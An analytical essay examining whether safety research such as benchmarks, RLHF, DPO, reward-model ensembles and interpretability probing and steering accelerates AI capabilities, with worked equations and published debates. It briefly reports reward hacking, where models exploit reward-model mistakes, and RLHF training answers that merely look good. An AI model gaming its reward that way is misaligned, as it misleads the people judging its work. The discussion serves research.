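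Safety researchers' own behaviour offers a better argument that these benchmarks had some effect. Ren and colleagues open their paper with a remark by the computer scientist David Patterson, "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field." People build safety benchmarks largely because they expect a good one to draw researchers to a neglected problem. Benchmarks presumably influence capability research too, though probably less, because developers already have customers and investors to tell them what to improve. Of the two, MMLU is more likely to have made a difference, because it appeared in 2020, when the commercial market for language models was small, and it is large enough to guide developers' everyday choices.

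### The case for measuring anyway

In the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant answers that governments can't restrict dangerous systems without a way to define a threshold. A politician who doubts that AI will ever be powerful may still agree to a rule that takes effect only if models pass a certain test. Open Philanthropy similarly argues, in a call for research proposals that mentions the safety commitments 16 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, that promises to act once a model reaches a given capability are worth little if nobody can measure that capability accurately.

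Benchmarks also help with forecasting. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* suggests that a broad set of tests of AI research ability would give early warning of systems that improve their own successors. GPQA Diamond was one of two benchmarks in Epoch AI's public database of test results when it launched, and the database is meant for decision-makers as well as developers. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, also includes GPQA Diamond. GPQA therefore has uses outside marketing, though not the one its authors described.

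How much this benefits safety is uncertain. A participant in the forum discussion doubts that any test result will cause alarm, and expects that only an obvious jump in ability or an accident that affects the public could do so. A respondent in the other discussion concedes that a test designed to convince sceptics may convince them to invest. GPQA also seems poorly suited to regulation. A government can't tell from a score of 96 percent on science questions what a model could do in a laboratory, and a test of a specific danger would be more useful for setting a threshold.

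The strongest reply to the charge of spillover is that developers would have built their own tests. Another participant in the same discussion suggests that companies already have plenty of internal benchmarks, so they gain little from a public one, while everyone else learns from it. OpenAI's announcement supports this for 2026. It reports results on internal tests of design, data science, database migration and medicinal chemistry, and OpenAI also ran some of its rivals' models on them.

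The reply is less convincing for 2020, when developers had fewer people and less money to spend on evaluation. It also doesn't address competition between companies. If OpenAI reports that it leads on a test nobody else can see, investors can't verify the claim, whereas anyone can check a lead on GPQA. Hiding the questions would therefore solve only part of the problem. If an independent organisation kept a test secret and published the scores, companies would find it harder to train on the questions but could still compete for first place. Oversight researchers, who need to show the questions to their own judges, would have to ask for access.

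## Learning from human preferences

Preference learning is a way of training models, so it can spill over into capabilities much more directly than publishing a test set, which doesn't change any model. Safety researchers developed much of preference learning, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Hendrycks and Woodside had already concluded in 2022 that learning people's preferences about tasks fails the test for spillover. Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work at OpenAI, still thinks it was worth doing.

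### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward. The score in a video game can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary. People can usually tell which of two summaries is better, though, and RLHF turns those judgements into a reward.

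*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to make its InstructGPT models. The team started with GPT-3, a model from 2020 that had only learned to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine model-generated answers to the same prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect data because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

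Next, the team trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The difference between two answers' rewards gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer one to the other. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one,

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

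This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, and Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives one summary 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so it predicts an 82 percent chance that a person will prefer the first summary. The loss is 0.20 if she does and 1.70 if she prefers the second, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the prediction or the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

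In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model in small steps so that its scores rise. To stop the model from drifting too far, the team subtracts a penalty from each reward:

score = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the summary with a reward of 2.0 has become 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3.0. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the score is 1.7. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

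The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, an online post, retells Christiano's story about a model that OpenAI rewarded for positive sentiment. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning from human preferences could work with modern neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave safety as one of its reasons. A robot with a badly designed reward may earn it without doing what people want, and the team hoped that communicating people's actual goals would help. The team also had an ordinary engineering reason, since many useful tasks, such as scrambling an egg, have no obvious reward function. Sorting research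 by aim would put the paper under both safety and capability research.

In the experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. The team estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in human labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. The method made human oversight of training affordable, as safety researchers wanted, but also lowered the cost of training systems for tasks that nobody could specify.

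One failure resembled problems that came later. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

OpenAI's alignment team produced InstructGPT five years later. In its best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the tuned model's answers 85 percent of the time. The tuned models also did better on some safety measures. In tasks such as summarising a text, their answers contained made-up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They gave about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked them to be respectful, but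 they were no less biased.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that plain RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original text prediction back into training removed most of the loss, and on one common-sense test the tuned model scored higher than GPT-3. RLHF therefore had little or no spillover if general capabilities are defined narrowly, as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. The spillover was much larger by the wider 2022 list, which includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, since Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

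GPT-3 had learned a great deal from its training text but often failed to apply it to the user's request. RLHF made that knowledge much easier to use, so the small model's advantage doesn't mean that it contained more knowledge than GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. The team concluded that investing in alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models, at least for OpenAI's customers. That finding could appeal both to safety researchers and to anyone who wanted to sell a language model.

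Obedience also has both benefits and risks for safety. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, and the team asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

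In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that it had trained with RLHF on conversations. Contractors' ratings had by then become part of making a mass-market product. (Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, which rate conversations, later turned out to track general capability fairly closely.)

### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF is awkward for a university group with few GPUs because the group has to train a separate reward model and then generate new answers throughout reinforcement learning, which is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method from Stanford that removes both steps by training the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers.

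The derivation starts from the last stage of RLHF, where the goal is a high reward minus the penalty for drifting. Earlier work had shown that the best possible model for this goal is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This model takes the original probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is of little direct use, because there are far too many possible answers to add up. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

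r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put this expression for the reward into the pairwise loss and replaced the ideal model π* with π, the model in training:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

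A language model can compute every probability in this formula, so no reward model is needed. Before training, π equals π_ref and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely. The term inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on each training step.

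The team tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to six billion parameters. When the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift from the original model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's version to a human-written one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as a procedure that uses much more computation, generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. These gains in quality are modest, and DPO's larger advantage is that it achieved them with almost no tuning and a much simpler training setup.

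Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO mainly as a simple, stable method that performs well. They do mention safety, writing that choosing a model's behaviour from its wide range of abilities is crucial to systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", and they refer to capable, aligned models. But none of the three tasks measures whether a model is less likely to cause harm. Even the dialogue experiment, which used an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, tested only how helpful the answers were. The grants they acknowledge included funding from Stanford's programme on generative AI in education and the US Office of Naval Research, but none from a safety programme. A funder sorting projects by aim would probably have classified this one as machine learning research with some relevance to safety.

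Efficiency is on the wide list of general capabilities, and companies adopted DPO quickly. The French company Mistral AI used it for the instruction-following version of its open-weight model Mixtral in December 2023. Meta used it for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its paper on the Llama 3 models reports that DPO needed less computing than PPO at large scale and performed better, especially at following instructions. In December 2024 OpenAI began offering DPO to customers adapting OpenAI's models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), like the original paper, describes DPO as much easier to implement and more stable. The adoption of DPO shows that large companies readily take up the inexpensive methods that suit university groups.

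### Reward model ensembles

Krueger's group at Cambridge worked on a problem that is much more clearly about safety. As a language model learns to earn more reward, its answers at first improve by people's standards too. Later, the reward keeps rising but the answers get worse, because the language model is exploiting mistakes in the reward model. This problem, called overoptimization, is a form of reward hacking.

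Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. The models should agree on ordinary answers but make somewhat different mistakes. The team tried three ways of combining their rewards R₁ to R₅:

mean: R = (R₁ + … + R₅) / 5

worst case: R = the smallest of R₁, …, R₅

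uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

Suppose four reward models give a bad answer a reward of 2 and a fifth mistakenly gives it 7, while all five give a good answer 2.5. The bad answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, so a language model that maximises the mean learns to exploit the fifth model's mistake. Two more cautious rules favour the good answer, which scores 2.5 under both because all five models agree on it. Taking the lowest reward gives the bad answer 2. Subtracting the variance of its rewards, which is 4, multiplied by λ = 0.5 gives it 3 − 2 = 1.

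Measuring overoptimization with real people would be expensive, so the team used a reward model with seven billion parameters instead, following earlier work by Gao and colleagues. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons for the smaller reward models and scored the final answers. In some experiments the team reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

One way to use a reward model is to generate many answers and pick the one with the highest reward. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over a single reward model, and by about 75 percent with the noisy labels. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, while the mean still overoptimized on noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small penalty for drift to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a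 penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the problem with other models and found that an ensemble that needs less computation because its members share most of their parameters also helps.

The gold score measures both whether the model avoids exploiting the reward model and how good its answers are, so the safety gain and the performance gain here are the same number. The formula for differential progress requires a separate safety score s and capability score c, which this experiment doesn't provide. The team could have added a test of mathematics or general knowledge, and its results might well have stayed flat, since ensembles don't teach a model new facts. But any company that uses RLHF wants a training process that can run longer before it goes wrong, and it is hard to see how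 the team could have fixed that fault without making the training work better.

The practical spillover may still be small. The largest language model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters, and Coste and colleagues left open whether the results hold for larger models or for training that keeps collecting new human judgements. Larger reward models also reduce overoptimization, and frontier developers can afford them more easily than Cambridge can. Christiano and colleagues had already averaged several reward predictors in 2017, so the basic idea wasn't new.

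### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Developers now usually combine several methods. Meta trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, with a small amount of imitation, then reinforcement learning, then a small amount of DPO. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used DPO before reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025.

Much of that reinforcement learning no longer depends on human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a program could check. It used preference-based reward models mainly for helpfulness and harmlessness on other prompts, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Human comparisons therefore probably contribute less to the growth of reasoning ability than they did to the success of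 the first chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these methods contributed to their 2026 models.

### Was the research worth its spillovers?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defends the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thinks this early work helped safety more than it harmed it. He doesn't claim that all RLHF research is good, and he wants each project to address a real failure of alignment.

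Christiano writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in the deeper problems of doing so, such as what happens when people can't judge an answer correctly. Proposals for supervising more capable systems, including debate, also need a reward learned from expensive human judgements. Christiano argues that researchers had to build the basic version first, to gain experience and see how it fails.

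Some critics reply that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to give answers that look good whether or not they are. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of such failures for study. That seems right for researchers, but companies may be satisfied once the visible problems are gone.

Christiano thinks the spillover was small because other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important, and because safety researchers were too few to account for much of the progress in AI. He also doubts that holding RLHF back would have helped, since people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress might have been more abrupt when they found out. His "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI in those years sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent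 and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A reader disagreed strongly in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The reader argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The reader compared its effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The reader also thought it far from obvious that others were about to do the same, since only Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had built a similar training process in the meantime. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was nearly two and a half years, not a year and a half as the reader said, which strengthens this point. The reader later quoted a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer application.

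Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to its convenient interface and better underlying model than to training on human preferences. He thought OpenAI could have achieved almost the same result by training it to imitate good conversations. Two similar OpenAI models allowed a rough test of this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that favoured text-davinci-003, but only modestly. Other readers pointed out that text-davinci-002 imitated outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it also depended on human feedback, and that the two models may have differed in other ways.

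The reader's counterexample was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in February 2023, which behaved so badly that the reader called it economically unviable. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as some people guessed, then RLHF was worth a great deal commercially. But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, and another reader thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job.

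Christiano and the reader disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. The reader estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that as plausible and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The reader guessed about 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected this money to go more directly into building powerful general systems. The reader also worried that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder. Both guesses cover the whole effect of ChatGPT, so the share due to RLHF must be smaller.

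Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, its effect on capabilities made it harmful. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the reader's argument leaves out timing. But developing RLHF earlier brings forward both the safety research and the products that build on it, so whether that helped safety overall depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

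Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for, including debate, didn't work well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to need stronger ones. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. The disappointing debate experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that the benefits were still limited in 2024.

Christiano's two reasons don't apply equally well to university research. Six people produced DPO, and Mistral AI and Meta were using it within about 14 months, so a small number of researchers doesn't guarantee a small spillover. His argument that others would have done the work anyway is more convincing here. Coste and colleagues list five other alternatives to PPO from 2023, and four appeared in April or May, shortly before DPO. If the Stanford team had not published DPO, developers would probably have used one of these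 or continued with PPO at a higher cost.

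## Reading and steering a model's internal states

Interpretability is the largest subject in Silva's count of safety papers. Most of this work examines a model without changing it, so it looks easier to separate from capability research than preference learning is. But people who understand how a model works can sometimes get better results from it, or build a better one.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. One can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as its mood or whether it is true, correspond roughly to directions in that space. A researcher can measure how far a point lies along such a direction, or push the point further along it and see what the model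 writes.

### Reading out what a model has learned

A model trained to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make mistakes they can't detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues at Berkeley and Peking University (2022) therefore tried to find out what a model treats as true without relying on its answers or on human labels. Their method, described in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, is called Contrast-Consistent Search.

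The method starts with contrast pairs. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version is true. They run the model on both and record its hidden state φ for each. The most obvious difference between the two states comes from the answer word itself. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts from the state of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

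Next, they train a probe, a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here θ is the direction they are looking for, b is a constant and σ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities in preference learning. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for the pair is

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

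The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a consistency term of zero but a confidence term of 0.25. The researchers answer the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

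Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05, so the method can find a direction that separates true from false without showing which side is true. Burns and colleagues outline a way to determine this without labels, but in their experiments they scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

They tested six models on ten sets of questions. On average, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for ordinary prompting after a correction for the models' bias towards one of the two answers. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the questions. The probe raised accuracy from 58.8 to 71.5 percent for T5 but lowered it by about 2 points for RoBERTa. When the team put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's didn't fall.

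The method only elicits knowledge the models already had. A probe trained on the same hidden states with the correct answers reached 83.7 percent accuracy, and Burns and colleagues point out that their method works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. As with much work on anomaly detection, a before-and-after test of the model itself would show no spillover, but the model and probe together answer these questions better than the model alone.

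That gain is probably of little use to a capability researcher, because anyone with correct answers to train on can build the more accurate, labelled probe. The unsupervised probe has an advantage only where people don't know the answers, which is also where scalable oversight needs help. Hendrycks and Woodside's worry that developers could exploit what a lie detector uncovers applies here too.

Spillover into capability research is of little concern if the probe finds something other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that Burns and colleagues' method removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent one is truth, though it may be something else. Burns and colleagues also didn't test models that deceive deliberately, so the safety benefit is unproven, as is the spillover.

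### Steering a model towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard (2023) went from reading the hidden state to changing it. They worked with LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers. The comparison is rough, since judging an answer is easier than writing one, but it suggested that the model had information it wasn't using.

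The team looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that look back at earlier tokens and carry information forward from them. They trained a separate probe on the output of every head. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3 percent of the time. The team then chose the 48 heads with the best probes. For each, they computed the direction θ from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. While the model writes, they add this to the head's output at every token:

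shift = α × s × θ

Here s is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength. The team settled on α = 15 for LLaMA, so it shifted each chosen head's activations by 15 standard deviations. The shift is the same at every token, so a developer can build it into the model's parameters and run the model without extra computation.

| Model | True and informative answers | True answers | Error in predicting web text |
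|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that can follow instructions. The team used 5 percent of the questions to find the steering directions for LLaMA and about half of them for the other two. The main score multiplies the truthful and informative scores. Dividing the main score by the truthful score shows that Vicuna's informativeness fell from about 93 to 84 percent, so it became more truthful partly by saying less. For LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5 percent, which was better than steering.

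Li and colleagues were clearly aiming at safety, but the measured effects on capability were mixed. When they tried the directions they had found with TruthfulQA on other tests, accuracy rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU and from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on a set of real search queries, but the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Answering questions across many subjects and predicting text are both general capabilities, so a researcher could report a gain or a loss in capability depending on which test she ran.

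Li and colleagues suspect that steering raised the MMLU score because MMLU's questions resemble TruthfulQA's in form. The model can't have gained new knowledge, because questions about popular misconceptions don't cover MMLU subjects such as international law. If they are right, the spillover into capabilities is small, and a developer could probably get as much from a better prompt.

### Steering a model towards better reasoning

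By 2025, researchers were using steering to study and improve reasoning. To learn what reinforcement learning changes inside a model, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added to the model's hidden states. Vectors in the middle layers often raised scores strongly. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors from only 100 training problems and tried the same vectors on two other small models. It judged them by how many of 500 mathematics problems a model solved.

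*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) bears most directly on the difference between eliciting and creating an ability. It compares base models with reasoning models, which it calls "thinking" models. Steering a base model with a handful of vectors, one for each type of reasoning step, closed part of the gap between them. The method worked best when the thinking model had been trained with reinforcement learning, closing most of the gap while steering only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. That is too few for the vectors to have supplied the answers. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Models trained to imitate a stronger model are different, because the stronger model may reason in ways the base model can't.

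If that conclusion is right, saying that a method "only elicits what was there" is a poor defence against concerns about spillover, because elicitation may account for much of the difference between a text predictor and a reasoning model that customers pay for. The defence still holds for a method like the Berkeley probe, but only because the gain is small, at 4 points on yes-no questions.

In the studies so far, researchers steered the model while it was answering. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, steered it during training. For each training question, they had the model write its own answer and used the difference between the average hidden states for that answer and the reference answer as the steering vector. As the model trained on the reference answer, they shifted its hidden states along this vector in a middle layer,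 chosen based on earlier work on steering. They then tested the model without steering, so any improvement has to be in its parameters.

A Qwen model with seven billion parameters trained with vectors scored 80.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 76.9 percent after the same training without them. On harder competition problems, it scored 47.4 percent, compared with 43.2 percent without vectors. A smaller Qwen model improved from 59.1 to 64.1 percent on GSM8K, but random vectors lowered its score to 54.8 percent, so the vectors' direction matters. The method slightly lowered the smaller model's programming score, and it did almost nothing for a Llama model with the standard settings.

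It is much harder to tell here whether the model already had the ability, because reference answers can teach it something new and the vector affects how much it learns from them. The experiments ran on two graphics processors, which a university group could easily afford, as could anyone else who reads the paper.

### Induction heads and the design of new architectures

Understanding can also help people design a different kind of network. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use attention to compare every token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples that part of the work. State space models avoid this by carrying a running summary x of the text:

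xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. In 2022, however, these models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the latest word is "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Okafor". The paper argued that these heads also play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off the induction heads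 in several models that were learning artificial sequences. The performance of the two smaller models fell to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), mostly at Stanford, used this work to find out what state space models lacked. They credit the Anthropic study with the argument that two simple tasks account for most in-context learning in transformers. In the induction head task, a model sees a special mark followed by a letter, and has to produce that letter when the mark appears again. In associative recall, it sees a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2". The percentages below are for small two-layer models.

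| Type of layer | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the new layer | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing models couldn't reliably recall what followed a particular token or compare tokens far apart. They designed H3 to do both. In the example, one part of the layer holds the previous token. If that token was "a", a multiplication passes the current token, "2", to another part, which stores it. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication outputs the "2".

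Fu and colleagues took the multiplications in this design from linear attention, an existing method that reduces the computation attention requires, not from the induction heads paper. Associative recall tests weren't new either, since *Zoology* (2023) traces them back to 2014. Anthropic's induction heads paper added a reason to believe that success on these toy tasks mattered for real language.

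On web text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the two older designs. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) H3's ability to do the tasks is a created ability, because the team trained the models from scratch and the older designs lacked it. Transformers already had it, so the contribution to AI as a whole was a more efficient way of getting nearly the same result. That is still spillover on the wide list of general capabilities, which includes efficiency.

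Interpretability's contribution to the rest is less clear. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the others beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the toy tasks, reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers. Much of the training speed came from FlashConv, an algorithm that uses graphics processors more efficiently and is unrelated to induction heads.

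This line of work continued through 2023, though its links to interpretability are weaker. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports an architecture without attention that matches the quality of a GPT model with 20 percent less computation. An online post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, says that Hyena builds on H3 and, like H3, was inspired by the induction heads paper. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced another successor, trains its models on an induction heads task and compares them with H3 and Hyena. This shows that the task had become a standard test, but doesn't by itself show that Mamba's design came from interpretability. *Zoology* uses the term "mechanistic design" for using findings about how networks work to build new architectures and learning algorithms.

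The *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that H3 and Hyena probably won't bring powerful AI much closer, but that they make the risk of publishing interpretability research more than theoretical. One commenter replies that researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, and that none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. The discussion dates from 2023 and doesn't cover later architectures.

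Some interpretability researchers want more such cases. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, says that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements, and it calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. A funder who treats all interpretability as safety research would also be paying for work on such methods.

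### Whether to publish interpretability results

H3 helped prompt a discussion about whether to keep interpretability findings secret. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, ask whether findings about how networks work could advance capabilities faster than alignment. Their case for publishing is that alignment is hard and needs many people, including newcomers outside private circles. Publishing also exposes the work to criticism, helps researchers' careers and makes the field more respectable in academia. Interpretability suits academic conferences better than most safety work because it is less speculative and overlaps with established fields.

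They describe several ways it could do harm. An interpretability finding might directly improve a model, although they knew of no such case. They also say it might inspire capability researchers, and report that two capability papers had cited the induction heads work as a core motivation. Or it might provide better tools. A developer who could see whether a network had learned a certain concept could test fine-tuning methods much faster.

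Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that interpretability had led to very few capability gains, and that most progress came from broad insights and trial and error. They don't find this very reassuring, because interpretability may not have been good enough to help anyone, in which case its benefits for safety and for capabilities would grow together. They add that a few results will have most of the impact, so a researcher can infer little about the effects of a sixth publication from five harmless ones.

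Their recommendation depends on the kind of result. Fundamental insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. They recommend sharing work with high capability potential among a few trusted people first. Detection methods, such as probes, seem less risky, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. Forum posts and preprints are intermediate steps between a private document and a conference paper. Each step reaches more readers, but a smaller share of them are interested in safety.

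By these criteria, Burns and colleagues could have published freely, while Anthropic should have hesitated before publishing its work on induction heads. Steering is harder to classify, because in 2023 it looked like a way to make a small model more truthful with few resources, but three years later Chen and colleagues used the same general technique to improve training in mathematics. Sharing work only within a private circle is also a poor option for a doctoral student, who needs publications and a public thesis.

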